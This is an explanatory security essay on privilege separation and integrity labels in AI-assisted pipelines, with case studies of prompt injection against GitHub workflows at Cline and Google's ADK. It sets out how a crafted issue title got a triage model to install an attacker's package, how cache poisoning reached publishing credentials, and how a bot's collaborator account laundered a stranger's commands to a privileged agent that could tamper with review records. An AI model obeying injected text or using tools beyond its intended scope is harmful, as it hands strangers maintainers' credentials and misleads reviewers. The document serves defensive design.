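# Trust zones and privilege separation in AI-assisted pipelines

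## Trust zones, privilege and why reading text can confer authority

In computer security, privilege separation means splitting a program so that the part exposed to untrusted input cannot itself perform privileged actions. A privilege is the ability to do something others cannot, such as publishing a release, reading a secret or paying a bill. Designers of mail, file-transfer and login servers developed the technique in the 1990s and early 2000s because those programs had to accept connections from anyone on the internet while holding administrative privileges on the machines they ran on.

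Language models, which continue a text one word or piece of a word at a time, have made the technique newly relevant. Companies now use them in automated pipelines to sort bug reports, review code changes, answer mail and enter invoices. Much of what the models read there is untrusted content, meaning any text or data that someone without authority over the system could have written or altered. This includes emails from strangers and a colleague's document if outsiders can edit it. Often the model also holds a credential, which is a password, key or token that other software accepts as proof of permission. A stranger who can get text in front of such a model may be able to control how the model uses the credential.

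Low-trust content must never confer identity or capability. For example, putting the finance director's name on a message must not give it the director's rights, and including a request for a new release in a bug report must not give the report the power to publish one. To follow this rule, designers divide a system into trust zones. The contents and components of each zone share one level of trust and one set of privileges. At the boundary between zones, designers put a gate, which is a check that determines whether something may pass and in what form.

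### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow the text's author instead of its operator. Riley Goodside posted a demonstration in September 2022 using OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He asked the model to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to do something else, and the model followed that instruction. Simon Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) describes the examples, including Goodside's attempts to prevent the attack with longer and longer warnings to the model. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) credits Willison with naming the attack.

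The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database then runs part of that text as a command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's values separately, so that the database can't run any part of a value as a command, whatever characters it contains.

No such second channel exists inside a language model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes, explains that a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. For that reason the agency thinks full mitigation of the kind that SQL injection allows may never arrive. Software that assembles a model's input does add markers to show where the operator's instructions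 stop and other text begins. But Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, point out that the markers are tokens like any others, and attackers can imitate them. (A provider can strip exact copies of a reserved marker from incoming text. It cannot strip everything that has a similar effect, since the model's response to the marker is itself something it learned.)

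Bhattarai and Vu define what a real separation of commands from data would require. A trusted component must classify each input as "command" or "data" by the authenticated channel it came through, never by its content. The classification must be checkable before anything executes, and no input classified as data may cause an operation reserved for commands. Processors meet this standard when they use a permission bit, rather than the bytes themselves, to determine whether a region of memory may run as code. From this definition, they argue that any separator that relies on content alone is forgeable, meaning that some text exists that will make the system treat data as a command with non-zero probability.

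The proof is only a sketch, and a failure rate of one in a billion would count as "non-zero", so how often attacks succeed has to be measured on particular models. The argument does rule out a guarantee that attacks will always fail. That matters more here than it would for ordinary software faults, because an attacker chooses the text and can usually try again.

### The confused deputy and ambient authority

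A stranger's text can redirect a model through prompt injection. The damage comes from what the model has permission to do, and the problem of excessive permissions is much older than language models.

In his 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) was stored in a system directory, along with a file where it recorded statistics. To let it write to that file, Hardy and his colleagues gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in the directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had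 a licence for that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler used its own permissions to access that file on behalf of a user who had no right to it. This makes the compiler a confused deputy, which is a component that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could reject file names in the system directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to use files there. Checking only for the billing file would leave every other sensitive file exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for programs to specify which of two authorities they were using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy recalls that the rule for whether a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen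 "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. The licence was what security engineers call ambient authority, which applies to whatever a component does because of who it is, with no check on who caused the request. His remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

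An AI agent (a language model that can call software tools) with a credential in its environment fits Hardy's description closely. The tools accept the credential on every call, no matter whose text led to it. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025, calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to do anything the model's tools can do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency adds that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

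The comparison is imperfect because a language model is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. A programmer could find the line in the compiler that writes debugging output and give it only the user's capability. A language model has no equivalent line, so if it holds capabilities for both the statistics file and the user's file, text in its input can influence which capability it uses. Capabilities still reduce what can go wrong, but designers also have to remove privileges from the component that reads the text.

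### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH is a free program that lets people log in to Unix machines over a network. In its original design, the process that handled each connection ran as superuser, the account that can do anything on the machine, until the connection closed. It needed that power to sign messages with the machine's private key and to create terminals for users. One programming error in the code that read network packets could therefore let someone take over the whole machine without logging in.

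Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the work between two processes. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. It runs under a user identity that nothing else uses, and before login it can access only an empty directory in the file system. A second process, the monitor, keeps superuser privileges and waits for requests from the first.

The monitor answers only requests listed in a fixed table, and which of these it permits depends on the stage of the login. At the start, the unprivileged process may request key exchange parameters and one signature. After the key exchange, it may ask only whether a user name is valid. Once it has that answer, it may submit a password or another proof of identity. If it sends a request that the current stage does not permit, the monitor shuts down and the connection ends.

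The design of each request matters as much as the number of requests allowed. The unprivileged, network-facing process can request a signature but not the private key, so an attacker who takes over the process cannot steal the key. It also cannot declare that a user has logged in. For a challenge-response login, the monitor creates the challenge, stores it and checks the response itself.

Separating privileges in OpenSSH took modest work. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of its 44,000 lines and added roughly 3,000 more. Afterwards, 68% of the code, counting outside libraries, ran without privilege. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the measurement noise. From the line counts, they made what they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate that two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no new privilege, assuming bugs are spread evenly through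 the code. I find the record of actual bugs more persuasive than this estimate.

They reviewed five known flaws in OpenSSH and its libraries, some of which were discovered only after they had written the new code. Each flaw could have given an attacker superuser privileges before the split, and the new design prevented this in every case. One flaw was in an external compression library, so auditing OpenSSH's own code would not have found it. OpenSSH's documentation now describes the separation as mandatory. An attacker who captures the unprivileged process can still open network connections from the machine or exhaust its resources. The attacker can also send malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug in the monitor, so the interface between the two processes needs the closest audit.

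Checking is also easier in OpenSSH than in an AI pipeline. The OpenSSH monitor can compare a password with a database and get a definite yes or no, but there is no database of correct summaries to check a model's summary of an email against.

### Integrity levels and certified upgrades

Splitting a program limits what each part can do, but it does not track data that a stranger has influenced, which can pass through many stages of a pipeline. The branch of access control that addresses this problem deals with integrity (who could have altered information) rather than secrecy (who may see it).

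Kenneth Biba worked out the standard rules in the 1970s, for military computers. Every program and every file has an integrity level. Under his strict policy a program may read only from its own level or above, and may write only to its own level or below. Suppose information passes through a chain of programs from a file $o_1$ to a file $o_{n+1}$. Each program sits no higher than what it read, and each file sits no higher than the program that wrote it, so

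$$i(o_{n+1}) \le i(o_1)$$

where $i$ is the integrity level. Low-integrity information cannot reach a high-integrity file, however many programs handle it on the way.

A high-integrity accounts program could therefore never open an email. Biba also described a softer "low-water mark" policy, which permits the read and then lowers the program's level to the file's level if that is lower. A program that opens one low-integrity file can then lose the right to write the files it needs for its work until it restarts. A third option, the ring policy, keeps all levels fixed, forbids writing upward and lets programs read anything.

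According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the ring policy trusts programs to process their inputs correctly, while the low-water mark policy assumes that a program may be contaminated by what it reads. An agent that keeps its credential after reading strangers' mail is in effect running under the ring policy, but a language model is a poor candidate for that trust.

Under these policies, an emailed invoice can never become payable. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a way to accept outside data, with commercial bookkeeping in mind. In their model, the data enters the protected records only through a procedure that someone has certified. For every possible input, the procedure must either produce valid data or reject the input. In their example of a purchase, nobody should authorise payment until others have properly recorded the order, the delivery and the invoice.

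Security engineers use the term endorsement when a gate that is entitled to raise an integrity label deliberately does so. The gate must be reliable for every possible input, which is a demanding standard. A few lines of code that compare an amount with a stored record can meet it, but a language model that judges whether an invoice looks genuine cannot, because the invoice is part of the model's input and can influence its judgment.

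### A zone model with four levels

These ideas combine into a small model. Every piece of data $x$ carries an integrity label $\ell(x)$, a number from 0 to 3 that records how far the system trusts its origin and that follows the data through processing. When a step computes an output $y$ from several inputs, the output takes the lowest label among them:

$$\ell(y) = \min(\ell(x_1), \dots, \ell(x_n))$$

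Each action $a$ has a required level $r(a)$, and the system runs a request $q$ for that action only if $\ell(q) \ge r(a)$. Only a gate may raise a label. It takes data at level $k$ and either returns the data at level $k+1$ or rejects it. The system stores the labels outside the text, where only trusted components can write them, so writing "level 3" in an email leaves its text at level 0.

In a hypothetical case, a furniture supplier emails a €4,800 invoice for forty chairs at €120 each, and the buyer's accounts pipeline has to get it paid.

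| Label | State of the invoice | What the gate into this level checks | What the label permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raw email, and any model output derived from it | No gate | Storage and extraction |
| 1 | Extracted fields | Each field has the right form | Purchase-order lookup |
| 2 | Matched invoice | Supplier, amount and bank account agree with the buyer's records | Request for release |
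| 3 | Payment order | The warehouse has recorded the delivery, and no earlier payment exists | Payment |

The email arrives at level 0. A quarantined model (a model instance that reads untrusted content and cannot call tools) extracts the supplier, order number, amount and bank account. Under the minimum rule, its output stays at level 0 because the email is one of its inputs, even though its instructions came from the operator at level 3. A gate made of ordinary code then runs checks, such as whether the amount is a positive number in euros and whether the order number has the right number of digits. It discards any other text and raises the fields to level 1.

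Level 1 means only that the fields are well formed. An injected instruction could have made the model write €48,000, and the form check would pass it. The next gate would catch the error because it looks up the purchase order, which lists €4,800. It also compares the bank account with the buyer's own register of suppliers. By the minimum rule, combining level-1 fields with a level-3 purchase order gives a level-1 result, and only the gate's endorsement raises it to level 2. That endorsement is reliable only if strangers cannot write to the purchase orders or the register. The last gate checks delivery and earlier payments, then issues a payment order at level 3.

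Suppose a compromised component or a programmer's shortcut sends the extracted fields straight to the payment service, skipping the match. The service refuses the request because it carries label 1 and payment requires 3. It doesn't need to determine whether the invoice is fraudulent, and it would refuse an honest one too. The release gate would also refuse the fields, because it accepts only level 2.

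The one-step rule prevents data from skipping a gate. Ordinary processing never raises a label and each gate raises it by exactly one, so anything that began as raw mail and is now at level 3 must have passed the form check, the match and the release check, in that order. A payment service that relied on ambient authority would pay after confirming only that the request came from the accounts pipeline, which is the same failure as in Hardy's billing file example. In practice, a service that checks labels also needs a way to verify that they are genuine, such as a signature from the gate that issued each one.

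A label records only which checks a piece of data has passed, so a dishonest supplier who really did deliver forty chairs of poor quality would still get paid. Separation also causes problems for honest suppliers. One who mistypes the order number gets stuck at level 1 until a person sorts it out, and the first gate discards an honest supplier's note about a change of bank details.

### Filling in a value and choosing the action

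In the invoice pipeline, the email supplies an amount and an order number, and fixed code determines what happens to them. Many agents instead read the email and then decide whether to pay, reply, forward the message or update the supplier's record. Untrusted data then selects the action rather than just filling in a value, so the email's author can use the agent to do anything its tools allow.

The model can express the difference by treating the choice of action as one more input. A request that asks for action $a$ with values $v_1, \dots, v_n$ has the label

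$$\ell(q) = \min(\ell(c), \ell(v_1), \dots, \ell(v_n))$$

where $c$ is whatever determined that the request should be for $a$. If the accounts program's own code makes the choice once the last gate has approved, $c$ stands at level 3. If a model makes it after reading the email, $c$ stands at level 0, and the payment fails even when every value in it is correct. Designers who want a model to do the choosing can give that job to a privileged model, a model instance that plans or calls tools and never reads untrusted content.

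Keeping strangers' text out of the choice of action is not enough, because the text can still supply the action's target. Hardy's user supplied only a file name. The compiler wrote its debugging output as usual, but to the file the user had named, and so overwrote the billing records. Bank accounts, web addresses and email recipients also specify targets. This is why the match gate checks the account against the buyer's register, not just whether the number is well formed.

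Bhattarai and Vu propose an architecture that relies mainly on controlling actions. A model that reads documents may propose actions from a finite list, and a deterministic checker outside the model allows or denies each one according to the user's identity, the labels on the data and a written policy. One of their sample policies denies any read of confidential material when the latest input was untrusted, unless the user confirms it. The design deliberately resembles OpenSSH's monitor, which they cite.

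They claim only that the checker can guarantee a denied action never runs, provided that it is built correctly and every action goes through it. It cannot stop harm through permitted actions, such as an unpleasant email from a user who has the right to send email. They also concede that good policies are hard to write. Their usability targets include wrongly blocking fewer than 5% of ordinary tasks, but whether real policies can meet such targets is an empirical question that their argument does not settle.

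### The vocabulary of GitHub Actions

Many of these pipelines run in software repositories. GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub, has its own names for the parts.

A workflow is a file in a repository that lists jobs for GitHub to run, each made up of steps. A trigger is the event that starts the workflow, such as new code, a proposed change (a pull request), a scheduled time, or a new issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request). On most public repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue, so a stranger can start a workflow triggered by new issues and supply the text it processes. That alone does no harm, because the maintainers chose the workflow's actions when they wrote it, but it becomes dangerous when a step passes the issue's text to a model that has tools.

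The runner is the machine that executes a job, usually a temporary virtual machine. Steps in a job share the runner's disk and can affect each other, so it makes sense to treat the job as a single trust zone. For each job, GitHub creates a job token, a credential that works only on the workflow's repository and expires when the job ends. The workflow file can restrict the token, for example to read-only access. Within those limits, the token is ambient authority, because GitHub checks what the token permits but has no record of whose text led to the request.

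A personal access token belongs to a user account and lasts until it expires or someone revokes it. It gives access to every repository the account can reach unless its owner restricts it, and actions taken with it appear under the account's name.

A secret is an encrypted value, such as the key for publishing a package, that maintainers store with GitHub for their workflows to use. When an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a public repository, GitHub by default withholds secrets from the resulting workflows and gives them a read-only job token. It doesn't apply these restrictions to issues, so a workflow that runs when a stranger opens an issue can use every secret named in its file.

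## The shared cache between Cline's issue triage and its releases

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant that developers install as a code editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that started Anthropic's model Claude whenever someone opened an issue in the project's GitHub repository. Claude was supposed to read the issue, look through the code and write a first reply. The workflow file provided two credentials, a stored key for Anthropic's service and a job token that could read the repository and write to issues. Neither could publish software, but on 17 February 2026, eight days after Cline deleted the workflow, someone used one of the project's own credentials to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line program.

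Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explained how a stranger could have started from an issue and obtained that credential. Saoud Rizwan (2026), in Cline's *Post-mortem*, confirmed the flaw and described the company's response.

### From an issue title to the release job

The triage workflow accepted issues from anyone with a GitHub account and pasted each issue's title into the model's prompt. It also let the model edit files, fetch web pages and run shell commands. Khan tested the workflow in a copy of the repository, using his own key. In every attempt, a crafted title got Claude Opus 4.5 to install a software package he controlled, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made. Installing a package can run a script written by the package's author. The model never sees that script, so being good at spotting malicious code would not have helped it. Rizwan calls the arrangement "functionally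 equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The triage job still looked like a poor target from its permissions. It could not change Cline's source code, and the jobs that published Cline ran on separate machines with secrets it could not read. Based on the permissions in the workflow files, triage and release would have been in different trust zones.

The two jobs shared a cache, however. The GitHub Actions cache is storage that outlasts the runner, where a job saves files, typically third-party libraries it has downloaded, so that later jobs can restore them to save time. Each entry has a key, a name that the workflow's author defines. Workflows on a repository's default branch, the main line of its code, share one cache scope. As Khan points out, code in such a workflow could read and write entries in that scope even if the workflow's file never mentioned caching, so a maintainer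 who reviewed Cline's triage file would have found no sign of the shared cache.

Cline's nightly release job started at about 2 a.m. UTC. It restored a folder of libraries from the cache, built that day's test version and published it. The folder's cache key included a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file that lists the exact library versions Cline needs. According to a comment in the workflow, the job would reuse the folder only if that file matched exactly. But the hash covered only the list, so anyone who could write to the cache could save different files under the expected key. The nightly job, which had access to the publishing credentials, would then restore and run those files.

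In terms of the four-level invoice model, the nightly job checked the form of a name and then treated the contents as fit for release. The cached files carried no integrity label to show that a job open to strangers had written them. The nightly job became a confused deputy, using its publishing authority on behalf of whoever had filled the cache. Unlike OpenSSH's monitor, which limits what can cross, the cache would carry any file, including programs.

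A job's permissions limit which actions it can request from GitHub, but they don't restrict the files it leaves behind for other jobs. A less privileged job can therefore affect a more privileged one through any state they share, even when their permissions are separate. To find these paths, a designer can start from the privileged job, list everything it reads, and check who can write each item.

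Willison reports that Cline's triage and nightly workflows used the same cache key. Neither Khan nor Rizwan says so, and the attack doesn't depend on it, because code running in the triage job could choose any key.

### How faster eviction helped an attacker

A job cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, and Cline's triage token lacked the permission to delete one. An attacker therefore had to get GitHub to remove the legitimate entries.

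GitHub gives each repository 10 GB of free cache. When a repository exceeds its limit, GitHub evicts the entries that have gone unused the longest. A job without permission to delete entries can therefore still remove legitimate ones by writing enough junk data, then save its own files under the same names.

The remaining difficulty for an attacker was timing, because GitHub used to enforce the limit once every 24 hours. After filling the cache, an attacker might have had to wait a day, then claim the evicted entries' names before a legitimate job saved its files again. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced that the check would run every hour from November. On 20 November, GitHub (2025) began selling extra cache space and described eviction above the limit as automatic.

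Khan and Rizwan both describe the new eviction as immediate, and Khan says the whole replacement takes minutes within a single workflow run. GitHub's two notices mention no interval shorter than an hour. Even with an hourly check, an attacker would no longer have had to keep the attack going for a day. GitHub had presented the change as a storage matter and warned users that caches might have to be rebuilt more often.

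### Nightly credentials that could publish production releases

Cline had protected its production releases better than its nightly ones. The production workflow did not restore anything from the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases. Cline could also have kept the nightly and production tokens separate, which GitHub allows. None of this would have helped once an attacker had a nightly token, because the sites that distribute the software apply their own rules about what a token can do.

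Cline published its editor extension through two of these sites, the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Both tie a token to a publisher rather than to a particular extension. One publisher account owned both the nightly and production extensions, so a token for the nightly extension could also publish the production one. Cline published its command-line program through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. A maintainer can restrict an npm token to one package, but Cline released the nightly and production versions as the same package, so this restriction would not have stopped a nightly token from publishing a production release.

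Although the job that held the credentials was named "nightly", they could be used to release anything the publisher could. By Cline's count, the extension had reached 5 million installs, and many of those copies would have updated automatically.

### The failed rotation and the release of 17 February

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried to reach Cline three more times, including with a message to its chief executive, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. The next day Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token.

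Rizwan explains that someone at Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The team then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. Trying to use the old token would have revealed the mistake, and Cline now requires such a test whenever it replaces a credential.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. It contained a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline's own program file was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version's. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later, at 11:23 a.m., and according to the advisory text at OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, it marked the bad version as deprecated at 11:30. Cline audited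 its other releases since December and found no further unauthorised versions. The editor extensions were unaffected.

Sai Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. The number of people affected may be different, since automated builds download packages too. Likhith writes for StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm and whose system flagged the release 14 minutes after publication. The upload came from an ordinary user account instead of GitHub Actions, and it lacked the signed record of origin that legitimate releases carried.

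Likhith describes OpenClaw as a persistent foothold because it can run in the background with access to a user's files and credentials. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), considers the impact low because the installation neither set up nor started that background service. Plate seems right about this release, but the harm was low only because of what the publisher chose to include. The publisher could have used the same token to release a version that stole passwords.

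### How the token got out

Cline confirms that the triage flaw existed, that the cache was shared, and that an outsider used an exposed npm token. The route from the issue to the token is an inference. Rizwan describes what an attacker "could" have done through the cache but gives no log of anyone doing it. Khan reproduced the first step, getting the model to run code, on his own copy of the repository.

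Circumstantial evidence supports the rest. Several of Cline's release runs failed between 31 January and 3 February. A clean-up step that very rarely fails did so without producing any output, and a restored cache entry seemed to lack the expected libraries. Khan recognised the silent failure as a trace of a cache-poisoning tool he had released as a demonstration. He calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it.

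Michael Bargury (2026) then found what looks like the start of the attack, described in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Bargury used public archives of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from 28 January. An unknown account had opened the issue in Cline's real repository and closed it about five minutes later. The issue's title closely followed Khan's tests. Khan had not yet published anything, but his test copy was public, and Bargury thinks the account's owner found the tests there.

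With high confidence, Bargury attributes both the theft and the February release to this account. The attribution of the theft is well supported, since the issue appeared three days before the strange failures began. The attribution of the release is weaker, because the archives show who opened an issue and what it said, but not what ran on Cline's machines or whether a stolen token later changed hands. The Hacker News goes further than this evidence when it writes that the chain Khan described "is exactly what happened". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that the actor "reportedly" exploited the workflow, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

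### Which remedy would have been enough

Suppose that the token did leave through the cache. Khan recommended three changes, and each would have cut the chain at a different place.

Removing the triage model's tools for running commands and changing files would have stopped this attack, as long as no remaining tool offered another way to run code. Khan would have let the model read files and make a few necessary calls to GitHub. A model restricted this way can't run the software to reproduce a bug. Cline removed AI triage altogether and says any future version will be read-only and have no shell. GitHub's later design for agents in workflows also starts from a read-only agent. Restricting or removing the triage model protects the cache only from the triage job.

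The attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, shows why that matters, although it required no language model. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how a pull request from an outsider's copy of the code triggered a workflow that could write to the main repository's cache. Eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change. This started the release workflow, which restored the attacker's files from the cache. According to InfoQ (2026), the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes on 11 May 2026.

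Khan's second recommendation, to keep caches out of every job that holds publishing credentials, would by itself have broken the attack chain at both Cline and TanStack. It works regardless of how the attacker got into the less trusted job, and it adds a few minutes of build time to each release. It is the strongest of the three recommendations, but it has to cover every job whose credentials can reach production. Cline's production workflow already followed this rule, but its nightly workflow did not.

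The third was to publish nightly versions under a separate package name and publisher, with credentials that work only there. An attacker could still have stolen the nightly tokens and sent malicious code to people who use nightly versions. But those tokens could not have published version 2.3.0 to everyone else, so this change would also have prevented the February release.

Cline also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. It now relies on trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived proof that an upload comes from a particular GitHub workflow. Such a credential, if stolen around the start of February, would have expired long before the 17th. But trusted publishing would not have stopped an attacker who published while still inside the nightly job. Essentially the same thing happened at TanStack, where the attackers' code obtained valid publishing credentials from within the release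 run. Likhith reports that Cline's earlier releases already used trusted publishing. If so, the old token had stayed valid alongside it, and Plate advises switching off such tokens as well.

GitHub has since restricted which workflows can write to the cache. A workflow that runs in the default branch's scope can no longer write to that cache if people without write access to the repository can trigger it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Anyone could trigger Cline's triage job by opening an issue, so under this rule the job could have restored files but not planted any. The restriction applies Biba's rule against writing upward, and Khan's advice to keep caches out of release jobs applies the matching rule against reading downward. Either one blocks the path through the cache from triage to release. Under GitHub's restriction, some projects need a second workflow,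 with a trusted trigger, to fill the cache. Scheduled jobs can still write to it, so an attacker who gets into one by another route can still use this path. In September 2026, Gooding reported a further setting for restricting a workflow's access to the cache (*GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, 2026).

Since May 2026, npm has also offered staged publishing, which applies at the end of the chain. According to GitHub, a new version waits until someone approves it with a second login factor, so the pipeline's token can no longer release anything alone. If this option had existed in February and Cline had turned it on for all uploads, version 2.3.0 would have been held for approval, unless the attacker also controlled an account that could approve it.

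## The bot account that passed a maintainer check in Google's ADK repository

Google develops the Python version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building AI agents, in a public GitHub repository called google/adk-python. By June 2026 the repository itself used AI agents. Some responded to anyone who opened an issue or a pull request, while others had more power and ran only when a maintainer asked for them in a comment. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, reported for the company Pillar Security that a stranger could have got one of the public agents to write that comment, which would have passed the check meant to keep strangers out. Unlike the path from triage to release at Cline, which ran through a cache that the workflow file never mentioned, this path ran through a public comment.

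### The maintainer check and the bot's account

The public zone held the triage agents. The pull request triage agent had only three tools, which let it read a pull request, add a label and post a comment. The restricted zone held agents that ran on Gemini, Google's language model. A dispatcher workflow responded to comments that began with a mention of the Gemini agent. It either passed the comment to the agent as a prompt or had the agent review the pull request.

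A single condition in the dispatcher separated the zones. GitHub records each commenter's relationship to a repository, and the dispatcher went ahead only if the commenter was an owner, a member of the organisation or a collaborator (someone the owners have invited to work on the repository).

This was more care than most projects take. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 1,033 reusable workflow components that their publishers had listed as AI-assisted or that turned up in keyword searches. Only 21 offered an explicit control over who could start them. About 300 of the 1,033 turned out not to use a language model, but even without those the share is under 3%. In 13,392 workflows that used such components, the team confirmed 496 cases that an outsider could exploit under the paper's assumptions.

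In *security*, a 5 June pull request to the ADK repository, DevVaibhav07 (2026) called the dispatcher's condition the "correct pattern" and proposed adding it to three triage workflows that anyone could trigger and that had access to secrets. The triage agent replied by asking for a testing plan. It posted as adk-bot, and GitHub displayed the label "Collaborator" beside that name.

The check was flawed because it relied on the collaborator label. The ADK team had given the triage agent an ordinary GitHub user account, made the account a collaborator and created a personal access token for it. Anything the agent posted therefore counted as a collaborator's comment, even text a stranger had induced it to write. The Hacker News explains that the gate checked who had posted a command but didn't check whether an outsider had manipulated that account.

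The four-level model shows what the dispatcher got wrong. Suppose an account $p$ posts a comment, the sources $s_1, \dots, s_n$ influenced its text, and the action it requests requires level $r$. The dispatcher tested the first of these conditions, but the boundary needed the second:

$$\ell(p) \ge r \qquad\qquad \min(\ell(s_1), \dots, \ell(s_n)) \ge r$$

When a maintainer types a command unprompted, both conditions give the same answer. When a model writes the comment after reading a stranger's pull request, the minimum is 0, however trusted the account is. The stranger's text has gained the account's standing, which could be called identity laundering. The dispatcher could not have tested the second condition, because GitHub records who posted a comment but not what influenced it.

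### The first chain, through the review agent

Lisichkin reproduced the setup in his own project, using one of his accounts in place of adk-bot. The triage agent at first ignored the request he had hidden in a pull request, because its instructions told it to apply the project's contribution guidelines. It complied when he presented the request as part of applying those guidelines. The agent posted a comment addressed to the Gemini agent, the dispatcher accepted it, and the Gemini agent started work on a prompt that a stranger could have written.

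The maintainers had meant the Gemini agent to act only through a connector offering a fixed set of GitHub functions. But its settings file had no list of permitted built-in tools, so the agent could also run any shell command. Code running on the machine could then read the job token.

This token could write to issues and pull requests but could not change code, and Lisichkin at first thought it weak. He changed his mind after reading *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026), which points out that permission to write to issues also lets the holder edit or delete other people's text there. The pull request permission lets the holder submit and dismiss reviews. In the real repository, GitHub's automation account had already submitted an approving review after a Gemini run, so the repository's settings also allowed approvals.

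Lisichkin used these permissions to build an attack that misleads maintainers. The attacker opens a pull request that mixes a real fix with malicious code, and waits for a maintainer to assign a reviewer. The attacker then opens a second pull request containing the injection, and uses the stolen token to alter the record of the first. They rewrite the maintainer's comment as a request for an automated review, add a favourable review from the automation account, remove the request for a human reviewer and change the labels. To the next maintainer who looks, it appears that a colleague sent the change for review and that it passed.

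Lisichkin staged all of this in his own project. Someone else had already gotten the real triage agent to post a harmless marker, which shows that a stranger's text could control at least part of what the agent wrote. Lisichkin does not report making the real agent call the Gemini agent.

### How a personal access token removed GitHub's loop protection

A GitHub rule would have stopped this chain at the comment, before the dispatcher started, if the triage agent had posted with its job token. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, events caused by a job token do not start new workflow runs. The rule has three exceptions, none of which covers comments. Two are for events whose purpose is to start workflows. The third is for pull requests that a workflow opens or updates, but the resulting runs wait until someone with write access approves them.

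The comment would also have appeared under GitHub's automation account instead of a collaborator's name, so it should have failed the maintainer check. With the personal access token, GitHub treated the comment as a user's action, which allowed it to start workflows. Because that user was a collaborator, the comment also passed the maintainer check.

GitHub presents the rule as protection against accidental loops, such as a workflow that responds to each new comment by posting another. It was never meant as a security boundary, and the same page explains that maintainers can get around it with a personal access token or the token of a GitHub App (a registered integration with its own identity). In GitHub's example, opening an issue starts a workflow that adds a label using a personal access token, and the new label then starts every workflow waiting for one.

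In that example, a stranger decides when the next workflow starts but can't change the label, because the maintainer wrote it into the file. In the ADK repository, a model wrote the comment after reading the stranger's text, and the comment became the next agent's prompt. So the same choice of token let a stranger both start the privileged agent and tell it what to do.

### The second chain, through the issue-fixing agent

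Within days, the ADK team added more automation, based on Google's Antigravity coding agent. An analysis workflow ran whenever an outsider opened an issue, and posted its findings as adk-bot. A separate fix workflow ran only when an owner, member or collaborator posted a short command under the issue. The agent then wrote a code change, pushed it to a branch in the bot's copy of the repository and opened a pull request. The Hacker News found a pull request the bot had generated on 4 June, so the system was in use.

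This gate had the same weakness as the dispatcher's. An issue could lead the analysis agent to include the fix command in its comment, and the comment would pass the check because adk-bot was a collaborator. Lisichkin reported this to Google on 5 June, three days after the first chain.

The consequences were more serious because the fix workflow was designed to write code. Its job held the bot's personal access token, a Google API key and a key to a service account, which is an account that programs use to log in to Google's cloud. The agent fetched the issue's title, body and comments, which strangers could write, so it was exposed to injection no matter who had started it. A maintainer who requested a fix without noticing an instruction buried in the issue would have triggered the same attack.

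The two workflows were also poorly separated. The analysis workflow ran the same agent script as the fix workflow, with the bot's token and the cloud credentials also in its environment. If a stranger could run code there, the maintainer check protected very little, because the token was available without passing it.

### Why the command allowlist failed

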